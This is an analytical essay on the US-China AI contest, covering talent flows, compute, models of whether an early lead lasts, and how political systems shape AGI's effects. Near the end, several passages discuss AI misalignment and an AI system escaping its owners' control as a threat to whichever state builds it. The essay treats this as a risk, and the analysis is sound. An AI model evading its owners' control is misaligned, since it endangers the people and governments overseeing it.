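China is short of chips but has many skilled AI researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours. Some writers treat chips as secondary. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the contest depends mainly on cultural and structural conditions rather than on chips or subsidies. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek showcases China’s great strides in nurturing AI talent* predicts that talent rather than machines will decide the winner. If they are right, forecasts that start from compute will keep underestimating China.

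### Staying and returning

DeepSeek is the usual example. A study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, reported in Fortune (2026), found that nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five foundational papers had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of those had returned to China. Brookings' description of the team as entirely educated in China is therefore slightly too strong.

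Several prominent people have also returned to China. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google, now heads research for ByteDance's AI arm, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, according to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. Headhunters quoted in InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026) counted more than 30 senior researchers who moved from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from single digits the year before.

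Far more people never leave China. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) finds that 69 percent of top researchers with a Chinese first degree now work in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. China has also passed the United States in the number of top researchers working there. Its share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent in the three years from 2022, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent (The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*).

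### Who counts as "top"

Ma and Yang define a top researcher as anyone who co-wrote a paper accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They assign people to the country of their first degree. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories come from profiles researchers fill in themselves on the conference's submission site.

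This definition has become looser as the conference has grown. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025, of whom Ma and Yang could trace 10,280. If the rest resemble those they traced, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, and the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. So the United States' share fell even though its number of researchers rose, and many of the new "top" researchers would not have qualified three years earlier.

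The sample also contains too many academics and too few people from industry. Peking University now ranks first among workplaces, a position Google held in 2022. Ma and Yang don't think this changes the direction of the trend for China or the United States. But it is a serious gap for anyone trying to predict who will build the strongest models, because companies that keep their methods secret publish fewer papers, and their best people may not appear in the sample at all.

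Stricter definitions of talent give conflicting results. A ranking of the world's top 100 AI scientists, compiled by a Chinese data company and a UN agency's China office, places half in China and another ten, of Chinese origin, in the United States (reported by Peng, in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*). *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) finds that major international awards hardly ever go to researchers for breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. But these awards often come many years after the work, so they are a better guide to where the best research was done in the past than to where it is done now.

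### Qian's figures

In a December 2026 essay, Qian argues that a few famous returnees do not amount to a brain drain. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

That number comes from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* They took an older sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, which accepted about a fifth of the papers it received, and traced the 100 who had Chinese first degrees and American jobs. Ten had gone to China and three to other countries. Under 2 percent a year therefore moved to China, in a period that included visa delays, espionage prosecutions that often collapsed, and a pandemic. But the ten were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups (one of them Moonshot), two took leading roles at technology giants, and five became professors at some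 of China's top universities.

Everyone in that sample had already reached the United States by 2019, so it provides little evidence about younger people. In *The Business Times*, Yu cites an analysis by *The Economist* of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad. The share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. InfoCom reports that the share of Tsinghua University engineers applying to American institutions has fallen from 50 percent before 2020 to 20 percent. The United States is keeping the people it has but attracting a smaller share of the next generation, as Sheehan and Zhuang also suspect.

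Qian also reports that Chinese-origin researchers made up 35.7 percent of top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. The figure probably comes from Ma and Yang's data. If so, "top" again means a NeurIPS author, and the share is about 1,250 of the 3,500 people they traced to American jobs. So a substantial share of the researchers China educates work in the United States.

Ma and Yang also find 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* wrongly presents this as one researcher moving to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. The ratio shows that China attracts very few Americans, even with the new visa and research grants that The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes. It excludes returnees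 such as Yang Zhilin, so it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers are going home.

### Staff and pay

Qian also reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and pay at Chinese laboratories was roughly an eighth of the American level.

The staff comparison exaggerates the difference in research capacity. Anthropic's headcount presumably includes many people who sell, support and manage its products, and DeepSeek is small by Chinese standards. ByteDance's model-building team is big enough to have lost nearly 70 technical specialists in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

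The evidence on pay looks contradictory. One headhunter told Mint that some Chinese clients let him match or beat Silicon Valley salaries. Ma thinks Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's (InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026)). ChinaTechNews puts the top packages at 20 million yuan, or $2.8 million. But in Ginger River Review's *What China’s AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, the recruiter Max Xiao says the great majority of people may still earn only $45,000 to $74,000 a year in cash. Multiplying that by Qian's ratio of eight gives roughly $360,000 to $590,000, which is believable for an American laboratory. Qian's ratio therefore probably describes ordinary employees, while the headhunters are talking about the few people their clients most want to bring back to China.

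### Researchers need chips

Even a large advantage in talent would not fully make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers use chips to test their ideas. Guo and Xu call compute arguably the most fundamental input to AI because it determines a country's capacity to invent algorithms, and they treat both talent and compute as necessary for breakthroughs. In economic terms, the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

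A simple formula gives a sense of how much talent would have to matter. Suppose that a country's research output is proportional to

Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ,

where L is its number of researchers, C is its compute, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on people. China has about 1.2 times as many top researchers as the United States, by Ma and Yang's count, and its leading laboratories have about a sixteenth of the compute. For the two countries to produce equal amounts of research, a would have to be about 0.94, with people counting some 15 times as much as chips. The comparison is rough, since one ratio covers whole countries and the other only the top laboratories. The formula is also generous to the talent argument, because it lets a country replace chips with people indefinitely.

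Good researchers can still make up for some of China's missing compute. Estimates of how much depend on the effect of distillation, which is disputed. China's lag is roughly five months shorter than its compute would suggest. If distillation helps as much as the Institute for Progress estimates, it accounts for the whole difference, without any contribution from superior talent. If it helps much less, skilled researchers are the obvious alternative explanation. Either way, China needs skilled people to use what it copies, rents or reads about.

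South Korea keeps 77 percent of its top researchers, a higher share than China does, and its university KAIST ranks third in the world on Ma and Yang's list. Yet with few chips, the country has fallen further behind the frontier this year.

A chip shortage also makes talent harder to recruit and use. Qian thinks researchers in the United States hesitate to move to China partly because they would have less freedom to try new ideas there. Within China, a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimates that only about a dozen companies can still afford heavy pretraining, the expensive first stage of building a model, and experienced staff are leaving large technology companies for specialised start-ups and traditional industries. These moves help AI Plus but do little to close the gap at the frontier.

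### If AI does the research

The value of a large pool of human researchers would fall if AI took over their work. A laboratory's workforce would then be mostly copies of its models, and its chips would limit how many it could run, so L in the formula would grow in proportion to C. If two countries have equal numbers of human researchers and a is 0.5, the one with 16 times as much compute does four times as much research. If AI replaced those researchers, the same compute advantage would give it 16 times as much research, and more once the higher quality of its AI researchers is counted.

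Before that, human talent might become more valuable for a while. If AI did nine-tenths of the work, progress would depend on the people who could do the rest, such as deciding which problems are worth working on. A small group of exceptional researchers could then matter more than China's thousands of conference authors.

### Talent in the scenarios

Scenarios usually treat talent as part of the background. RAND's 2023 study treats the flow of technical talent to Silicon Valley as a feature of the American system. In *AI 2027*, secrets reach China through stolen files rather than returning researchers. Talent is not one of Brannen's two drivers, and Anthropic's policies for securing a good 2028 don't cover immigration, although visas are among the easiest things for the US government to change.

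Both governments are changing the rules. The US government has restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers for years, and Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. EdexLive relays a warning that the data may not yet show the effects of recent restrictions, because many of the people in Ma and Yang's study chose America years ago.

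Beijing has been making it harder for AI experts to leave China. Yu writes that after the AI start-up Manus moved to Singapore and Meta showed interest in buying it, Chinese authorities investigated the deal and reportedly barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. Yu also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials have been advising leading AI experts since early 2025 not to visit the United States.

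### A scenario of mass return

A scenario in which talent changes the outcome might begin with the United States refusing to renew Chinese researchers' visas after a spying scandal. A precedent is the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States deported in 1955 after years of suspicion, and who went on to lead China's missile programme.

Using the traced researchers, a sixteenfold gap in compute and a at 0.5, the effect of a return on this scale would look like this:

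| Chinese-origin researchers in the US who return | Working in China | Working in the US | China's research output relative to America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 | 3,500 | 27% |
| A tenth | 4,325 | 3,375 | 28% |
| Half | 4,825 | 2,875 | 32% |
| All | 5,450 | 2,250 | 39% |

More of the change comes from what the United States loses than from what China gains, so the United States could limit the damage by recruiting elsewhere. If nobody returned but the compute gap shrank from sixteenfold to fourfold, China would reach 55 percent, well above the result of a complete return. These results depend heavily on a, the weight on people. If a were 0.8, China would start at 66 percent and a complete return would raise it to 116 percent.

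The scenario therefore has to assume either that people count for much more than chips or that China gets many more chips at about the same time. It also needs a far stronger push for researchers to leave the United States than any in the past six years, when a tenth of Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten researchers, went to China. Surveys of intentions are poor evidence for such a push. In March 2025 about three-quarters of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States told *Nature* that they were considering leaving (RIETI's *China in Transition*), but the survey covered all of science, and considering a move is much easier than making one. The returnees would also have to join frontier laboratories before AI had taken over most research, whereas half of the ten who went to China became professors.

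Qian doubts that even a real brain drain could change frontier progress during a possible slowdown by American companies. This is probably right about the number of researchers, since new teams take time to become productive. The argument is less convincing about knowledge, because someone who has led part of a frontier project remembers which expensive experiments failed, and a new employer can use that within weeks. Yu reports that in January Alibaba hired Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini. A scenario might need only a few dozen such returns, about as many as headhunters already count in a year.

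China's exit rules may discourage researchers abroad from returning. InfoCom reports that new regulations allow the government to stop citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten national industrial or technological security. A researcher in California who knows valuable secrets has reason to hesitate before moving to a country that might not let them leave.

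## Whether an early lead lasts

There is a good case that no country will stay ahead in AI for long, because knowledge leaves the leading laboratories through researchers who change employers, published papers and copied models. Leads in other technologies have usually worn away. But AI might help its owner pull further ahead by doing research and earning money to buy more chips. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model for RAND to work out when each of these forces would be stronger.

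A decisive economic advantage is an early lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer catch up. It depends on whether the gap is growing, so a country that is 10 percent ahead and pulling away could have this advantage, while one that is three times as rich as its rival but losing ground does not. Sytsma leaves open whether the richer country could turn its wealth into military or political control, which a decisive strategic advantage would require.

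### Three gaps

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. The technology gap (Δx) is the difference in how good their AI and production methods are. The deployment gap (Δz) is the difference in how much of their work AI does, and the hardware gap (Δh) is the difference in the chips, data centres and power they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

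The gaps change each year as follows, with Δy standing for the income gap:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The τ term applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
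| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks (below zero) or widens (above zero) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much a higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
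| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware slows deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The first equation covers learning from experience, so it counts only AI that a country has the hardware to run. In the second, better AI spreads more widely, and in the third, a richer country buys more hardware. The three λs stand for everything else that closes gaps, such as imitation, licensing and investment by the follower. If a λ is −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. Only λx can be positive, in which case being ahead in technology makes it easier to get further ahead. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion.

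### Capital and hardware

Income also depends on ordinary capital such as factories and machines. With Δκ as the gap in capital per worker,

Δy = 0.3 × Δκ + 0.7 × (Δx + Δz).

A leader that becomes twice as productive also becomes twice as rich if investors respond to the higher productivity at once. If capital adjusts slowly, the leader is at first only about 1.6 times as rich, and it gains the rest over many years as it saves and builds. Real economies fall between these two cases.

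Hardware is slack when a country has enough to run all the AI it wants to use, and binding when a shortage limits what it can run. Capital can be fast or slow in either case, which gives four cases in total. With slack hardware, slow capital delays the income gap but doesn't affect whether it grows, because the loop between technology and deployment runs without capital. With binding hardware, slow capital adds conditions, but the main one is the same as with fast capital.

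### When the gap feeds itself

Take slack hardware first and leave out the minus signs. A given technology gap pushes the deployment gap up by ρ times its size each year, while the deployment gap shrinks by a share λz of its own size. The two effects balance when the deployment gap is ρ/λz times as large as the technology gap. At that size it adds βρ/λz times the technology gap back to the technology gap each year, and imitation removes λx times the technology gap. The gain is larger than the loss if

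βρ > λxλz.

With binding hardware and fast capital, the loop runs through money instead. A technology gap raises the leader's income, the income buys hardware, and the hardware lets the leader run more AI and learn from it. By the same reasoning, now with the minus signs, the lead feeds itself if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

If λx is negative, these tests determine whether the gap widens. If λx is positive, the gap always widens within the ranges Sytsma uses. RAND's four worked cases show what the tests imply.

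| RAND's case | Slack hardware: βρ and λxλz | Binding hardware: βμ and λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 and 0.0625, so the gap shrinks | 0.0005 and 0.06, so it shrinks |
| Stable gap | 0.08 and 0.0225, so it widens | 0.01 and 0.015, so it stays bounded |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 and 0.04, so it widens | 0.09 and 0.02, so it widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 and −0.01, so it widens | 0.015 and 0.005, so it widens |

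The flywheel case is the most surprising, because its technology, deployment and hardware gaps would each halve in about three and a half years on their own. The gap widens anyway because use and improvement reinforce each other so strongly. With spare hardware, the logarithm of the gap would eventually double every year, so a twofold lead would become fourfold and then sixteenfold. But deployment would soon exceed the available hardware, and the logarithm would then take about four and a half years to double. This flywheel resembles the loops that Luong sees in Chinese open models and factories. Sytsma's newsletter post about the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, suggests that China's skill at deploying AI and building infrastructure could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models.

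Only the shortage of hardware keeps the stable gap between leader and follower from growing without limit. The gap shrinks, but it takes about 32 years to halve, so a follower might not notice the difference between a stable lead and a permanent one.

That case is also close to the threshold. With λh at −0.15, the hardware gap halves in 4.6 years without intervention. If export controls slowed the follower's chipmakers enough to bring λh to −0.11, halving would take 6.3 years. The right-hand side of the test would then fall from 0.015 to 0.009, and the lead would become self-reinforcing. So in this model, moderately effective chip controls could turn a lead that fades into one that lasts, although the values of β and μ in this case are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

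### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these inputs, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each input uniformly from its range. Sytsma set the head start to last 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading.

About a fifth of the runs converged. In about half, or 2,024 runs, the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. To open a gap that large from parity, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. These runs also count as decisive economic advantages, so the label doesn't indicate how large the gap is.

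A longer head start made the gaps larger but hardly changed how often they closed. With fast capital, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a 24-month one, while the converging share stayed at 20 to 22 percent. This follows from the tests, which do not include the head start. In this model, the head start affects how far the follower falls behind, but whether the lead lasts depends on how strongly technology, use and income reinforce each other. Much of the argument in Washington is instead about how many months ahead the United States is.

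Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had an intelligence explosion, meaning a positive λx. Another 80 runs reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two did so through the flywheel alone, presumably because deployment almost always ran short of hardware first. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion took only three years.

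### What the percentages depend on

The result that half the runs end in a hundredfold gap reflects the model's inputs more than the likely future. λx ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, and progress is self-reinforcing in the 62.5 percent of that range above zero. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would therefore be expected to have an explosion. On that estimate, about 78 percent of the runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of those without one, and more than half of the latter converged. A reader who gives an explosion a one in ten chance, but accepts everything else in the model, should expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time.

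The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Recent software progress doubles the effect of a given amount of compute every six months, and Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying, which gives a rate of about 0.5 a year. But if the leader's research runs at a constant multiple of the follower's speed, the gap on a logarithmic scale grows by a constant amount each year. The model instead multiplies 0.5 by the existing gap, so a leader that is twice as far ahead pulls away twice as fast. A constant increase of 0.5 a year would still be very large, but imitation could eventually balance it.

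The ranges for β and ρ extend from no effect to a very strong one because there is no evidence to narrow them. The product of β and ρ averages 0.25, more than twice the highest value that λxλz can take without an explosion. With slack hardware, a typical run would therefore diverge even without an explosion. The shortage of hardware must be the main reason so many of those runs converged.

All the inputs also stay constant for 20 years, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if imitation got stronger as the gap grew, a gap that grows without limit under constant inputs would instead settle at some very large size. Stronger imitation seems likely, because there would be more to copy.

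The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma also works out a version without this assumption. A decisive economic advantage is still possible in that version, but extra deployment adds less to output while people do much of the work, which weakens the loops that run through deployment. The model also assumes that AI stays under control and does what its owners want. Because the runs leave out worlds in which the leader builds AI it cannot control, Sytsma's hundredfold gaps cannot be treated as the likely reward for winning and weighed against the risks of racing. The model also omits alliances, trade and any political response to a country becoming 20 or 50 times as rich as its neighbours.

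### What a follower could do

Sytsma reran the hundredfold cases with the follower acting once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. The medium version reduces β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 6 percent of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 68 percent of those without one. Where the gap still opened, denial delayed it by about one year with an explosion and five years without one.

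The second policy, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's products out of other countries. Its medium version worked in less than 1 percent of the explosion cases and about 15 percent of the others.

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is very hard to stop once it starts, but this result depends heavily on how strong denial is assumed to be. Weak, medium and strong denial lower λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. If λx can be anything from 0 to 0.5, these cuts make it negative in 4, 8 and 12 percent of cases, and the three versions succeed in 3, 6 and 12 percent. So denial appears to work about as often as it cancels the explosion by making λx negative. A policy that reduced λx by 0.2 would presumably do much better, but the model doesn't show whether such a policy exists. The 68 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

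Acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Strong denial prevents about a quarter of the explosion-driven gaps if it begins well before the fivefold point. But a follower that acts early has much weaker evidence and could easily mistake an ordinary lead for a permanent one. It is also unclear what denial would mean for China in practice, because the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain, so at present the leader restricts the follower.

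### How quickly rivals could copy

Two 2025 papers cast doubt on whether any lead would last long enough for these loops to matter. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes what it calls the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a country can turn an early advantage in AI into a lasting geopolitical one. Part of its evidence is that the cost of running models fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in the two years to October 2024. *Against racing to AGI* argues that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, and that with today's security no company can stop a determined state from stealing its models.

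Falling costs are the weaker argument for fast copying because the leader benefits from them too, as it does from efficient Chinese model designs. The case for fast copying therefore depends mostly on distillation and theft, which mainly help the follower.

Both are also limited, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Hindustan Times compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can keep up with the boat but never overtake it.

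Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this idea into a model. The follower makes some progress through its own research, at a speed a, and also copies a share δ of the gap each month. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles at

(v − a)/δ.

In an invented example, the leader gains 10 points a month, the follower gains 2 from its own research, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 80 points, or eight months of the leader's progress. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows to 180 points, but the lag grows only to nine months. The lag never exceeds ten months, however fast the leader goes.

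In this case the lead lasts but gets no longer, which is neither of the outcomes in RAND's model. This seems to fit the past few years, in which Chinese models have stayed some months behind while the frontier moved a long way. People who say that copying is fast and people who say that leads are decisive could both be right, because a lag of the same length covers far more progress during an intelligence explosion, as it does in *AI 2027*.

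Gan uses the model to estimate how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. The follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows and must rely more on its own, slower research. These figures imply that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The six and 12 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project rather than measurements, and the result depends on them. In a simpler version of the calculation, the share would be 94 percent with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag.

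In this calibration, copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. At that rate, a gap would halve in six or seven months, whereas in RAND's model the fastest imitation takes more than two years to halve a technology gap. In the flywheel case with binding hardware, replacing RAND's λx of −0.2 with about −1.28, the yearly equivalent of Gan's rate, raises the right-hand side of the test from 0.02 to 0.128. That exceeds the left-hand side of 0.09, so the lead would no longer reinforce itself. The comparison is rough, because Gan's rate is for frontier AI and RAND's is for the technology of a whole economy, which includes many things that are harder to copy. But RAND based its range partly on how quickly ordinary research becomes obsolete, which may be a poor guide to a technology that rivals can query through a customer account.

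Copying could also become harder. The leader could keep its best models for its own use, so rivals couldn't distil them. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will fall away once AI systems do the research. Hardly any humans would know the important secrets, and a company made up of AI systems has no employees for a foreign agency to recruit. On this view, a head start of years would certainly be enough for even a small country to outgrow the rest of the world, and months might be, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

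Secrecy is the best answer to the argument from copying, but it requires a company to give up a good deal of revenue. A laboratory that hides its models cannot sell them, and its competitors at home will sell theirs. Secrecy would probably need either a government order or a model so useful inside the laboratory that the company would accept losing customers. The follower's shortage of chips would also matter more once AI did the research, so in Gan's terms the follower's a would fall further behind v while δ shrank.

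### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) reaches a similar question from economic growth. Economies have mostly grown exponentially, which keeps the ratio between them constant if their growth rates are the same. After AGI, output could pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so growth itself might speed up. Forethought illustrates this with a curve on which an economy's output at time t is

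Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the pace. If k is 0.01 and two economies start at 2 and 1, the larger is three times the size of the smaller by year 25, six times by year 40, and 51 times by year 49. Neither has to do anything hostile for this to happen.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks this is plausible, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half, and a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take the United States alone to about 70 percent.

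Forethought considers copying a more serious objection. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so much of the new machinery would be too. A German manufacturer could use American AI to build robots in Germany, which would then build more robots there. Rivals could also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how to copy it. To prevent this, Washington would have to block a vast number of profitable sales, making Americans poorer in the short run for the sake of a larger share of the world economy later. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. This would most likely be an American-led alliance that extends today's chip controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

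Such an alliance might not last. If 51 of 100 equal partners can cut off the other 49 and leave them behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might prevent this. But a government deciding whether to join would have to consider whether it was more likely to end up among the 26 or the 25.

### What a winner does next

If copying is fast, the country that builds AGI first has a limited time in which to use it. Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, and the writer Gwern asks what the lead would be for. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern supposes that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China, and that this shocks Beijing into a national emergency effort to build its own. Washington then has millions of AI workers and about a year. Gwern wants supporters of racing to state plainly what they would do with it, and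 lists some possibilities:

- hacking Chinese AI projects on a massive scale
- getting the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China
- sharing or licensing the technology to buy China off
- doing nothing, and enjoying growth of 10 percent or more until the Chinese systems arrive

The last option achieves little. If China began to grow just as fast one year later, the United States would stay about 10 percent further ahead. The gap would keep widening only if one of the feedback loops in the RAND or Forethought models became dominant, and in RAND's simulations such a loop rarely produced a very large gap without an intelligence explosion. Licensing gives away the lead, which was the purpose of the race. Hacking and air strikes might preserve the lead, but they risk war with a nuclear power and would have to continue for as long as China wanted AGI.

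Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts possible futures by whether superintelligence is achievable, whether catching up is easy, and whether China is racing. If superintelligence is achievable, catching up is easy and China is not yet racing, the United States leads alone for only a "fleeting" period. It could try to block everyone else, or use the time to strengthen its own and its allies' defences and build safeguards against loss of control. Better defences would stay useful after the lead has gone, which fits Frelinger and Mueller's preference for resilience over a race. But they are a much smaller gain than the lasting dominance people usually mean by winning.

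Gwern argues that asking its AGI for a plan might not help the winner, because the AGI's best ideas might be ones the government was already unwilling to carry out. The precedent is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project lost its original purpose once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb project, but the Americans finished the bomb anyway, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to get one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could. Gwern thinks this would have been a workable way to keep the monopoly, at least in theory, but was never going to happen. The United States was the only country with the most powerful weapon in the world for about four years, several times the lead that Gwern allows it in AGI, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

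## Whether it matters which state builds it

Nobody knows whether Stalin's government would have shown as much restraint with a nuclear monopoly as the United States did, and much of the worry about China controlling advanced AI depends on a similar guess about how the Communist Party would act. But some of AGI's effects on the balance of power would probably be the same whichever country built it.

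### Five ways to gain or lose power

CNAS names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and "downstream political effects". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Of AGI's effects, early economic growth depends least on the builder's political system. AGI would help a factory make more goods whether it was in Ohio or Shenzhen. But the political system affects who gets the money. A government that relies on taxes needs people to work, but it would need them much less if its machines produced most of the country's income. Oil has had a similar effect. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has stayed one, whereas several Gulf monarchies have used oil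 money to avoid taxing their people or answering to them. If AGI works like oil, it will tend to strengthen whatever kind of government already exists.

Influence over information depends much more on who builds the system. Watson's *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot cuts off users who ask about Xi's biography or the Cultural Revolution. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, Xi told the Politburo that the Party could not stay in power for long unless it mastered the internet. A Chinese AGI that advised hundreds of millions of people abroad would probably have the same restrictions. American companies shape their models' answers too, but they compete with one another, and no law requires them to protect a ruling party. Open weights reduce the difference, because a developer in Brazil can retrain a downloaded Chinese model to discuss the Cultural Revolution.

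New weapons would work for any government. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay for the Chinese army's newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) argue that if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first. That would make every well-armed rival more dangerous, democratic or not. The builder's political system and disputes mainly affect which countries have the most to fear, such as Taiwan if the builder is China or Iran if it is the United States.

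An AI system that escaped its owners' control would be equally dangerous whichever state built it. The state that built it would be among the first at risk, since a system that could defeat a rival superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat that state's too. A state's political system can affect only how likely an escape is, by influencing how careful its laboratories are.

The political effects at home would probably differ between the two countries. If AGI caused mass unemployment, American voters could throw out their government. Chinese leaders could suppress protests for longer, but they would get less warning of how angry people were. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, already counts threats to Party rule among the dangers of AI, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*.

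As CNAS points out, AGI does not turn into power by itself, and political systems may differ more in how they apply it than in whether they can invent it. Beijing can order ministries and state banks to adopt a new system, while Washington mostly has to buy or persuade. This should help China use AGI faster, but it could also spread a bad use faster, because officials told to make something work are reluctant to report that it doesn't.

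### Four phases

CNAS also divides the contest into four phases, but warns that they could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can see it arrive. The political system of the state that builds AGI probably matters more in some phases than in others.

| Phase | How much the builder's political system matters |
|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Somewhat: it affects how openly laboratories report accidents and whether the other side believes a government's promises |
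| One state is about to get it | Little: any government in second place has a reason to steal or sabotage |
| One state has it and the other doesn't | Most: no equal can restrain the owner |
| Both states have it | Mainly for their own people and for countries that depend on their systems |

In the second phase, whether a state is ahead or behind probably predicts its behaviour better than its political system does. CNAS recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. In *AI 2027*, China is behind and steals the technology.

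### Rule without enforcers

Anthropic's argument that AI could free autocrats from their dependence on human enforcers applies mainly to the third phase. Human enforcers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, elite KGB troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. But refusal doesn't always prevent a crackdown. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army court-martialled him and went in without him.

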